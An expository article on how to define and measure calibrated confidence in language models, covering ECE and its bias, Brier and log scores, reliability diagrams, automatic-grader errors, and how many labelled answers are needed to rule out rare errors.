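# Calibrated Confidence for Language Models Without Labelled Data

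## What it means for a stated probability to be calibrated

Some of the answers a large language model gives are wrong, and they often sound as fluent as the right ones. One remedy is to attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct. These numbers can be trusted if they match how often the answers are correct, which statisticians call calibration. For example, about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

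The standard example is a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if, for every probability t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days they gave a probability t of rain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites this definition from the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982). Doctors need calibrated probabilities too. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a system that reads eye scans, where a 0.1% chance of disease and a 30% chance would probably lead a doctor to different decisions about further tests, even though disease is unlikely in both cases.

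Most methods for producing these probabilities learn from questions whose answers someone has marked right or wrong. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) argue in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that suitable questions are becoming scarce, because models train on vast amounts of scraped text and now answer many known questions correctly. Whether calibrated confidence is possible without marked answers depends a good deal on what calibration requires.

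### Some terms

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which can be words or fragments of words. Kalai and colleagues give the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, repeating until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

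Language models are trained in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. The second trains the base model to follow instructions, please users or reason at length. The resulting post-trained model is often less well calibrated than the base model.

A label is a record, from a person or an answer key, of whether an answer is correct. Researchers who use labelled answers to fit a confidence method fit it on one set of questions, the calibration set, and check it on another, the test set. Hager and colleagues fitted theirs on 1,000 easy questions and tested it on harder ones, including 198 science questions written by experts. The sets must be separate because fitting alone can make a method look good on the calibration set. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration* that a medical risk model's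 average prediction will match the event rate among the patients it was built on. That match is therefore no evidence that the model's predictions are accurate for other patients.

### The definition

Write C for the confidence attached to an answer, and let Z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated over a stated population of questions when

E[Z | C] = C

The left side is the average of Z among answers with the same confidence, which is the fraction of those answers that are correct. The equation has to hold at every value of C that occurs.

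A calibrated model's confidence must match its accuracy at each confidence level, not just on average. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 with confidence 0.9 and 400 with confidence 0.5. Calibration requires 540 correct answers in the first group and 200 in the second, or 740 in total. If the model instead gets 500 and 240 right, the total is still 740 and the average confidence of 0.74 matches the overall accuracy, but answers marked 0.9 are right only 83% of the time and answers marked 0.5 are right 60% of the time.

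The second model has only what Van Calster and colleagues call "mean calibration", the first of their four levels. The second level, weak calibration, also requires that the predicted probabilities are on the whole neither too extreme nor too close to the average. The equation above corresponds to the third level, moderate calibration. The fourth, strong calibration, which they call utopian, requires the predicted risk to be right for every possible combination of a patient's characteristics.

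### A model and a population

The definition refers to a population of questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that calibration "depends crucially on the distribution" of questions. A made-up example with two clinics shows how much the distribution matters.

Suppose a model reads a patient's case notes and answers whether the patient has a certain disease. It answers "ill" for 90% of patients who have the disease and 30% of those who do not. It assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every "ill" answer and 0.875 to every "not ill" answer. Two clinics, A and B, each send it the case notes of 1,000 patients. At clinic A, 500 of the patients have the disease, compared with 100 at clinic B.

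| Answer | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill", confidence 0.75 | 450 of 600 correct (75%) | 90 of 360 correct (25%) |
| "Not ill", confidence 0.875 | 350 of 400 correct (87.5%) | 630 of 640 correct (98.4%) |
| All answers | mean confidence 0.80, 80% correct | mean confidence 0.83, 72% correct |

Whether a model is calibrated depends on which patients it assesses. The model is perfectly calibrated at clinic A, but at clinic B it is overconfident overall, and badly so when it answers "ill". At both clinics it detects the same share of sick patients and wrongly labels the same share of healthy patients as ill. Its calibration differs because clinic B has many more healthy patients.

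EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital around heart surgery, became less well calibrated over time, though its ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk was 7.6% and 2.8% died. Calibration can also worsen when a model is used in a new place. *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* reports that a model built on births in New York City ranked mothers in South Carolina and Florida about as well as those in New York, but systematically overpredicted their use of hospitals after birth. Adjusting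 one constant in the model fixed this, but finding the right constant requires labels, in this case outcomes from the new place.

When a model overestimates risk, the reason is usually that the disease is rarer among the patients it is used on than among those it was developed on, but there are exceptions. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a heart-disease model developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. The model still overestimated risk in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had it.

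For a language model, the population is the mix of questions its users send, and the language of those questions alone can affect calibration. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compares eight model families across more than 100 languages and finds systematic differences in calibration between English and the other languages. Nakkiran and colleagues list the wording of the prompt, worked examples in it, step-by-step reasoning and the randomness of sampling among the things that may change calibration, so a result applies only to the setup in which it was obtained. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the questions a method was fitted on and those it is used on. Rudner and Toner stress that good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on data that differ in some meaningful way.

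### Accuracy, ranking and consistency

A model can be calibrated without being accurate. For example, a model that gets 30% of its answers right and gives each one a confidence of 0.3 is calibrated. A more accurate model can also be less well calibrated than a less accurate one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested language models on clinical questions. On the paediatric questions, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89% correctly and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama's confidence was better calibrated.

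A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions on a test correctly, and a forecaster gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated on this test because its stated confidence matches the model's accuracy, but it lacks discrimination, the tendency to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Since every answer gets the same confidence, the forecaster's AUROC is 0.5, the same as expected from random guessing.

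*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) describes a language model that gave confidence 0.937 for every patient in a clinical dataset, although 68.3% of its predictions were correct. Replacing 0.937 with 0.683 would have calibrated the model on those patients, but a doctor still couldn't have used its confidence to distinguish one patient from another. The researchers trained two substitutes. The first cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.254 to 0.043, but its AUROC was only 0.551. The second had a calibration error of 0.080 and an AUROC of 0.71. The second would probably be more useful for picking out patients whose predictions are doubtful, even though it is less well calibrated.

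The opposite failure is to rank answers perfectly but state confidences that don't match accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 correct ones with confidence 0.995 and 50 wrong ones with confidence 0.985. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, but the average confidence is 0.99 and only half the answers are correct. Ranking measures cannot detect this mismatch because they depend only on the order of the confidences.

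Two medical models can rank patients about equally well and still differ in calibration. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham. NICE Framingham ranks patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimates their risk. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, it selects 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 selects 110.

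Consistency is also different from calibration, because a model that gives the same answer each time may be repeating one mistake. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten independent tries it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. One of those answers must have come up in at least five of the ten tries, so a confidence score based on agreement would have given a wrong answer 0.5 or more. Disagreement can also mislead. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name an animal that lives in the desert. Ten samples might name ten different animals, all of them correct.

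### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to 1,000 answers, half about cardiology and half about dermatology. It is right on 95% of the cardiology questions and 65% of the dermatology questions, so it is right on 80% overall and E[Z | C] = C holds. But a dermatologist who relies on the stated confidence will overestimate the model's accuracy on dermatology questions by 15 percentage points.

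Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested twelve base models on four benchmarks, 48 pairings in all, for regions of overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel in the overall calibration figure. They used labelled answers to train a system that separates these regions by grouping questions by the direction of the error. In 18 of the pairings, the worst region's calibration error exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. Some models, though, were overconfident more or less everywhere, which is easier to fix.

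*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) has a more striking example, but it rests on much less data. The model was generally underconfident, with 100% accuracy and a mean confidence of 75% to 85% in most conditions. But on patients with conflicting signs of Alzheimer-type disease and depression, accuracy fell to 44.4% while mean confidence stayed at 72.8%. That condition had only nine trials, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

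A stricter requirement, multicalibration, is calibration within every group on a list, even where groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) explains that if medicine is on the list, the scores can be trusted on average across medical questions. Multicalibration also gives some protection when the population changes. If confidence is calibrated within cardiology and within dermatology, a clinic that sends more questions about one and fewer about the other still gets calibrated scores, as long as the questions within each specialty stay the same. However, somebody has to write the list in advance, and each group needs its own labels. Making the groups finer and finer eventually leads to strong calibration, which requires a separate guarantee for every kind of question, and there is nowhere near enough data to check that.

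### Confidence in an answer, confidence in the model

Sampling creates a further ambiguity, because a model may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. A stated probability could then mean the probability that a particular answer is correct, or the probability that the model gets the question right when asked. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the corresponding standards response calibration and capability calibration. If the model is right on 60 of 100 attempts, the ideal response confidence is 1 for each of the 60 right answers and 0 for each of the 40 wrong ones, while the ideal capability confidence is 0.6 for all 100.

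Yang and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome), the capability score equals the expected response score minus the variance of correctness across samples. If a model states confidence 0.6 and is correct in 60% of samples, the expected response score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The variance is also 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the capability score is zero, the best possible. The expected response score in this example comes entirely from the randomness of sampling.

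Capability and response confidence differ a lot in practice. When 100 answers per question were sampled from the model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, questions on which one sampled answer was wrong had capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1. Capability is the right target for deciding how many attempts to make or which model to send a question to, while someone about to act on one answer needs response confidence. A perfect capability number, attached to each sampled answer, also satisfies E[Z | C] = C, because 60% of the answers marked 0.6 will be correct. But it gives every answer to the same question the same number, so it cannot separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

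### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model's confidence can be low because it lacks the relevant knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question is unclear (aleatoric uncertainty). *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) illustrates the first with a well-defined question about a niche or recent fact, and the second with "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't specify the sport. Hager and colleagues note that larger models tend to have less epistemic uncertainty, but that greater size or more training cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty.

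The division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty doesn't quite fit language. Goloburda and colleagues object that the uncertainty in an ambiguous question is reducible, because the user can clarify the question. They also treat questions with several correct answers, like the one about desert animals, as a separate case. If the system lacks knowledge, it should abstain or look the fact up. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask what the user meant, and if there are several correct answers, it can give one.

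A single confidence number cannot distinguish between sources of uncertainty. To measure the effect, Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions in three versions each, one per source of uncertainty, and ran 16 confidence methods on five models. They scored each method by how much rejecting its least confident answers improved the quality of the rest, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is random rejection. All 16 methods did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers scored 0.611 on the plain questions and 0.262 on those with several correct answers.

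Ambiguity also makes it unclear which answers to label correct. For the unclear questions, Goloburda and colleagues counted a request for clarification as correct and any definite answer as wrong. A marker who accepted the champion of any sport would record different values of Z, and the same confidence would have a different calibration. Calibration therefore depends on the marking rule as well as the population.

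### A cost rule

The numbers matter most when somebody acts on them. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, a correct one costs nothing, and passing the case to a person costs D, including whatever mistakes that person makes. If confidence C is calibrated, the expected cost of letting the model answer is (1 − C) × L. That is cheaper than D only when

C > 1 − D/L

With L = 100 and D = 2, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so the model should answer only when its chance of error is below 2%.

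This is a form of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives an error a cost of 1 and a refusal a cost of c, and states the rule as refusing whenever the most probable answer has a probability of at most 1 − c. Kalai and colleagues propose building the same rule into tests of language models. The instructions would state a threshold t, and a model would earn 1 point for a correct answer, get 0 for "I don't know" and lose t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.98 the penalty is 49 points. The clinic's costs give the same ratio, since a correct answer costs 2 less than a referral and a wrong one costs 98 more. Such scoring rewards a model for abstaining when it should, but it does not ensure that the model has the right probability to compare with the threshold, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns.

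The result depends on whether that probability is accurate. Suppose 1,000 answers each have a stated confidence of 0.99. If 99% are correct, the 10 errors cost 1,000, compared with 2,000 for passing every case to a person. If only 95% are correct, the 50 errors cost 5,000, so four percentage points of overconfidence turn a saving of 1,000 into a loss of 3,000. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn against using Chow's rule when confidence scores are estimates instead of true probabilities, which in practice they always are. They add that using one threshold for all cases assumes calibration is equally good everywhere. The cardiology and dermatology example shows how that assumption can fail.

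As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes, the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability falls. Once that probability is known to exceed 0.98, it makes no difference whether it is 0.985 or 0.999, so calibration errors far from the threshold do not affect the decision.

Both extreme forecasters from before do badly here. The one that always gives 0.7 never reaches the 0.98 threshold, so every case goes to a person and the model saves no money. The one with the perfect ranking gives 0.995 to correct answers and 0.985 to wrong ones, so all 100 answers are above the threshold. The 50 mistakes cost 5,000, whereas having a person handle all 100 cases would have cost 200. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would send only the wrong answers to a person, but choosing that threshold requires labels showing that the answers given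 0.985 are wrong.

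## How calibration is measured, and how many labelled answers it takes

The direct way to check calibration is with labelled answers. Each label is only a 0 or a 1, so researchers need many answers with similar confidence to estimate what share of them are correct. The more precise the estimate has to be, the more labels they need.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) describes the usual construction, in which the researcher groups the answers by confidence, plots each group's share of correct answers against its average confidence, and joins the points. If the confidence is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

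The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each group weighted by its size. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, set it out for M groups of equal width between 0 and 1:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |A_m − C_m|

Here N is the number of answers, n_m is the number in group m, A_m is the share of those that are correct, and C_m is their average confidence.

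Suppose a model gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.95 and 40 answers a confidence of 0.60. It is right on 51 of the 60 (85%) and 26 of the 40 (65%), so the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The ECE depends only on the size of each gap, so it doesn't show that the model is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.60.

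### The choice of groups

If a researcher puts all 100 answers into one group, the average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.77, so the ECE falls to 0.04 even though the model hasn't changed. The ECE falls because the overconfidence at 0.95 and the underconfidence at 0.60 now partly cancel. Narrower groups prevent this cancellation, but they can't prevent it in the cardiology and dermatology example, where all the answers had the same confidence.

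Measured ECE can depend heavily on the number of groups. Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of next-token probabilities in two language models, using between 5 and 500 groups. When they calculated ECE separately for each token in the vocabulary and averaged the results, the average varied with a relative standard deviation of 41% for one model and 45% for the other. Many tokens were too rare for a reliable estimate, with 71% appearing at most ten times in a test set of 5,000 sentences. Pooling all the tokens before grouping cut the variation to about 8%.

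### Calibration error from chance alone

Narrow groups hold few answers, so their accuracy is noisy. ECE counts chance deviations in either direction as error, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets an ECE above zero.

Suppose such a forecaster gives confidences close to 0.5 on 200 questions, and a researcher sorts them into ten groups of 20. The number of correct answers in a group varies like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, so the standard deviation of the group's accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11. The average absolute deviation of a roughly normal quantity is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the expected ECE from chance alone is about 0.09.

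The same calculation gives the expected ECE of perfectly calibrated forecasters on larger tests, again with ten equal groups:

| Labelled answers | Confidence near 0.5 | Confidence near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20,000 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

Cutting this error in half takes four times as many labels. The bias is also smaller when confidence and accuracy are both high, which makes it risky to compare the ECE of models with different accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found this problem in image classifiers, where the number of groups determined whether the bias was larger or smaller for more accurate models.

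Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 images per simulation. The standard ECE with 15 groups of equal width was consistently well above zero. The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method for correcting confidence. Roelofs and colleagues compared three such methods on ten real image classifiers, and choosing by ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three of the classifiers.

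Recent work on language models uses tests small enough for this bias to matter. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tests on 600 questions at a time, in 12 groups of 50. A perfectly calibrated method would average an ECE of about 0.03 there if its confidences were near 0.9, and about 0.06 if they were near 0.5. The paper averages results over ten random splits of the data, which makes them steadier but doesn't remove the bias. It also reports the Brier score and AUROC, which don't depend on groups.

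### Corrections, smoothing and tests

The simplest improvement is to give every group the same number of answers instead of the same width. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced the bias of every grouped estimate they tried. To choose the number of groups, they proposed adding more as long as accuracy still rises from each group to the next. With this rule, choosing by ECE gave the best correction for seven of the ten classifiers instead of three.

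Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) treats each group's observed accuracy as its true accuracy, estimates how much random variation in a fresh sample would further raise the ECE, and subtracts that amount. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) speeds up the calculation by replacing repeated random draws with an integral. The correction is a heuristic and removes only part of the bias. For the forecaster near 0.5 with 200 questions, it would lower the average ECE from 0.09 to about 0.05.

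Smooth ECE uses a weighted average instead of groups. To estimate the accuracy at a confidence of 0.8, it averages over all the answers, giving the most weight to those with confidence closest to 0.8. This gives a curve rather than a set of points. Nakkiran and colleagues draw their diagrams for language models this way, with a thicker line where there are more answers and a cross at the overall average confidence and accuracy. Smooth ECE has a rule for choosing the width, which sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance, but Nakkiran and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 and *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) used 0.1. In the 2026 paper, the smoothed diagram mostly agreed with the grouped one.

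*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the upward bias by splitting the labelled answers into two sets. The method uses four fifths of the answers to predict whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level of confidence. It then uses the remaining fifth to measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the predicted direction. A wrong prediction lowers the result, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true error.

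V-ECE, a new method for estimating calibration error, was tested on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, with simulated labels so that the true error was known. Most of the methods that estimate the error on the same answers they are fitted to overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. But ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) with equal-size groups was about as accurate overall as the default version of V-ECE. The smallest test set had 915 cases, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the methods would perform on tests with 200 questions.

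A single estimate also needs a margin of error. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) provides intervals for a version of ECE that uses squared gaps, and these were shorter than intervals from repeatedly resampling the data. *T-Cal* (2022) offers a significance test for whether the observed gaps are larger than chance would produce in a calibrated model. The test can detect miscalibration only if accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence. If accuracy jumped up and down between confidences of 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803, no realistic number of labels would reveal the miscalibration.

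Passing a calibration test means little if the test set is small. Even in the easiest case, where every answer has confidence 0.9 and the true accuracy is 0.87, it takes about 850 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score, the average of (C − Z)², needs no groups. Lower is better. Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the forecaster states c. The expected score is

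p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the second is zero only when c = p, so stating p gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and stating 0.9 scores 0.25. The absolute difference |C − Z| lacks this property. Under it, stating 0.7 scores 0.42 on average and stating 1 scores 0.30, so a forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

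A score is called proper if reporting your true confidence gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper, and so is the log score, which is −ln C for a correct answer and −ln(1 − C) for a wrong one, where C is the stated confidence. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. For a wrong answer, raising the confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the Brier penalty only from 0.980 to 0.998, but increases the log penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. A wrong answer with confidence 1 makes the log score infinite.

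The Brier score and the log score can rank methods differently. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting confidence from language models on 455 trivia questions with hand-checked labels. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it compared the probability the model gave to the text of its answer with the probability it gave to the word "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The second method had a slightly better Brier score (0.053 against 0.057) but a much worse log score (0.588 against 0.209). The log score is probably the better guide where one confident mistake could do serious harm.

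### The parts of the Brier score

A Brier score combines calibration with other qualities. If every answer in group m has the same confidence C_m, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σ (n_m / N)(C_m − A_m)² − Σ (n_m / N)(A_m − a)² + a(1 − a)

The calibration part is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The resolution part, which is subtracted, measures how much the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy a, so a method scores better when it separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. The base-rate part, a(1 − a), depends only on how often the model is right.

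For the 60 answers at 0.95 and the 40 at 0.60, a is 0.77. The calibration part is 0.0070, the resolution part is 0.0096 and the base-rate part is 0.1771, so the Brier score is 0.0070 − 0.0096 + 0.1771 = 0.1745. Correcting the confidences to 0.85 and 0.65 would remove the calibration part and lower the score to 0.1675. Lowering it further would need a method that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

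Smooth ECE and its diagrams leave out resolution. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that this made it hard to choose between two ways of correcting confidence, because the trade-off between them involved resolution.

### A benchmark to beat

The forecaster described earlier, which uses the model's overall accuracy a as its confidence in every answer, has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is a(1 − a). Any useful method should score below this, which requires its resolution to exceed its calibration error.

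A model can get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) by stating the same confidence for every question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions whose answers were right half the time on average. Always stating 0.5 gave an ECE of 0.00, but its Brier score of 0.25 only equalled the benchmark.

The benchmark changes the interpretation of some of Estienne and colleagues' results on the trivia questions. Their third source of confidence was a number the model wrote alongside its answer.

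| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy a | a(1 − a) | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, probability of the answer's text | 0.763 | 0.181 | 0.234 | 0.306 |
| Ministral-3-8B, probability of "True" | 0.763 | 0.181 | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| Ministral-3-8B, stated number | 0.769 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.159 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, probability of the answer's text | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.092 | 0.182 |
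| Gemini 2.5 Pro, probability of "True" | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated number | 0.963 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.016 |

Only one of the six clearly beats its benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidences have the lowest Brier score and ECE in the table, but they do no better than stating 0.963 every time. But with only about 17 wrong answers, this test could easily miss a small advantage.

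### Why easy questions flatter an overconfident method

If a method always gives a confidence of 1, its ECE and Brier score both equal the model's error rate. On questions the model gets 98% right, the method's ECE is 0.02 and it looks well calibrated. On questions the model gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.40. The method is equally uninformative on both sets, but its ECE is lower on the easy one because the model makes fewer mistakes there.

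Estienne and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using the probability of "True" as confidence. The error rate was 0.087, the ECE was 0.086 and the Brier score was 0.087. The AUROC was 0.523, barely better than chance. Always stating a confidence of 1 would have produced practically the same figures, even though an ECE of 0.086 might pass for decent calibration.

Xia and colleagues found that calibration results depend heavily on the questions. Averaged over their models, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.15 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones about equally well on both, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.66. Its Brier score on PopQA was 0.59, while always stating 0.5 would have scored 0.25. A test of calibration therefore needs questions that the model sometimes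 gets wrong, and those are becoming scarcer as models improve.

### Wrong labels from automatic graders

All these measures assume that the labels are correct, but people rarely do the labelling. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% used automatic graders, most often another language model. Of the papers that used automatic graders, only 23% checked them against human judgement.

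Even random grading errors distort measured calibration. Suppose a grader mislabels 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 95% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.95 are correct, but the grader will mark only 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% as correct, so the model will look overconfident by 4.5 percentage points. At a confidence of 0.5, the errors cancel out. Random errors also pull AUROC towards 0.5, but *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that, with enough data, they affect all methods equally.

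Systematic mistakes are worse because they can change which method looks best. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) traces some of them to the length of the answer. If a grader tends to mark long answers wrong, and a confidence method tends to give long answers low confidence, the method will seem to detect errors even if length has nothing to do with correctness. Kalai and colleagues note the opposite mistake, where language-model graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. *Addressing Pitfalls* found that a researcher could improve a chosen method's ranking just by selecting the grader.

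Errors in automatic grading may lower the measured performance of the best confidence methods the most. Ilia and Aziz evaluated seven confidence methods using hand-graded answers from four small models, then repeated the evaluation with automatic graders. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the best method had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, which fell by an average of 0.11 with good graders and 0.22 with middling ones. The worst method's AUROC was 0.69 with human labels and fell by only 0.07 and 0.05. Graders that agreed with humans about equally often could still produce different rankings of the methods. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether a grader leads to the same conclusions about confidence as human labels do. They found that a relatively small number of human labels was enough to tell good graders from bad ones, and their own hand-graded sets had about 100 answers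 per model and dataset.

Estienne and colleagues compared hand-checked labels with those from an automatic grader, which looked for an exact match and used Gemini 3 Flash when there was none. The automatic labels overstated the error rate of all seven models. For Ministral-3-8B, the error rate was 36.9% with the automatic labels and 23.7% with the human ones, and the ECE of its "True" probabilities was 0.188 with the automatic labels and 0.063 with the human ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the error rates were 7.5% and 4.4%, so at least two in five of the answers the grader marked wrong were correct. A grader needs to be more accurate when the model it grades makes fewer mistakes.

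### How many labels it takes to rule out rare errors

In high-stakes uses, the important question is often whether the answers above a confidence threshold are wrong less than, say, one time in a thousand. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

If a model gets all n answers in a test right, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is below the 2% limit in the earlier cost example therefore takes about 150 answers. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000, or about 4,700 if one answer is wrong.

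The 3,000 labelled answers must all be above the threshold, and their questions must be drawn independently from those the model will be asked in use. If only one answer in five passes the threshold, the model has to answer about 15,000 questions to produce 3,000 for labelling. A model only slightly better than the limit will usually fail the test. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without a mistake. The grader must also be nearly perfect, since a grader that wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 correct answers would reject about three of the 3,000. The same arithmetic applies to audits of a system already in use.

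### Measures proposed in 2026

Estienne and colleagues propose their own metric, ECUASₙ, which measures how useful a model's confidence C is for deciding whether to accept an answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and γ for passing a case to a person, the rule is to accept an answer when 1 − C is at most γ. Since γ varies between users, ECUASₙ averages the penalty from following this rule over all values of γ from 0 to 1, and n sets the weight given to each value.

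With n = 1, all values of γ count equally. For open-ended questions, the penalty is then (1 − C)² for a right answer and 1 + C² for a wrong one, which averages to the Brier score plus the error rate. With n = 0, low values of γ count most, which suits settings where mistakes are far worse than referrals. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 2.4 at confidence 0.9 and 4.6 at confidence 0.99.

A common alternative is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate among accepted answers over all thresholds. Like AUROC, it ignores calibration. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the trivia questions, stated confidence and the probability of the answer's text had almost the same area, 0.024 and 0.025, but ECUAS₀ strongly favoured the text probability, with values of 0.462 and 0.272. The new metric assumes that people treat the confidence as a probability and minimise their expected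 cost. If they instead choose a threshold by trial on labelled data, the risk-coverage area may suit them better. If they know their costs, they can calculate the expected cost directly.

Xia and colleagues propose three measures that need no correctness labels. Robustness is how little the confidence in an answer changes when the instructions are reworded. Stability is how little it changes between answers that mean the same thing, and sensitivity is how much more it changes between answers that mean different things. They tested ten confidence methods on 11 language models, using ten wordings of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Most methods scored above 0.9 out of 1 for robustness and stability, but none scored above 0.25 for sensitivity on SciQ or PopQA.

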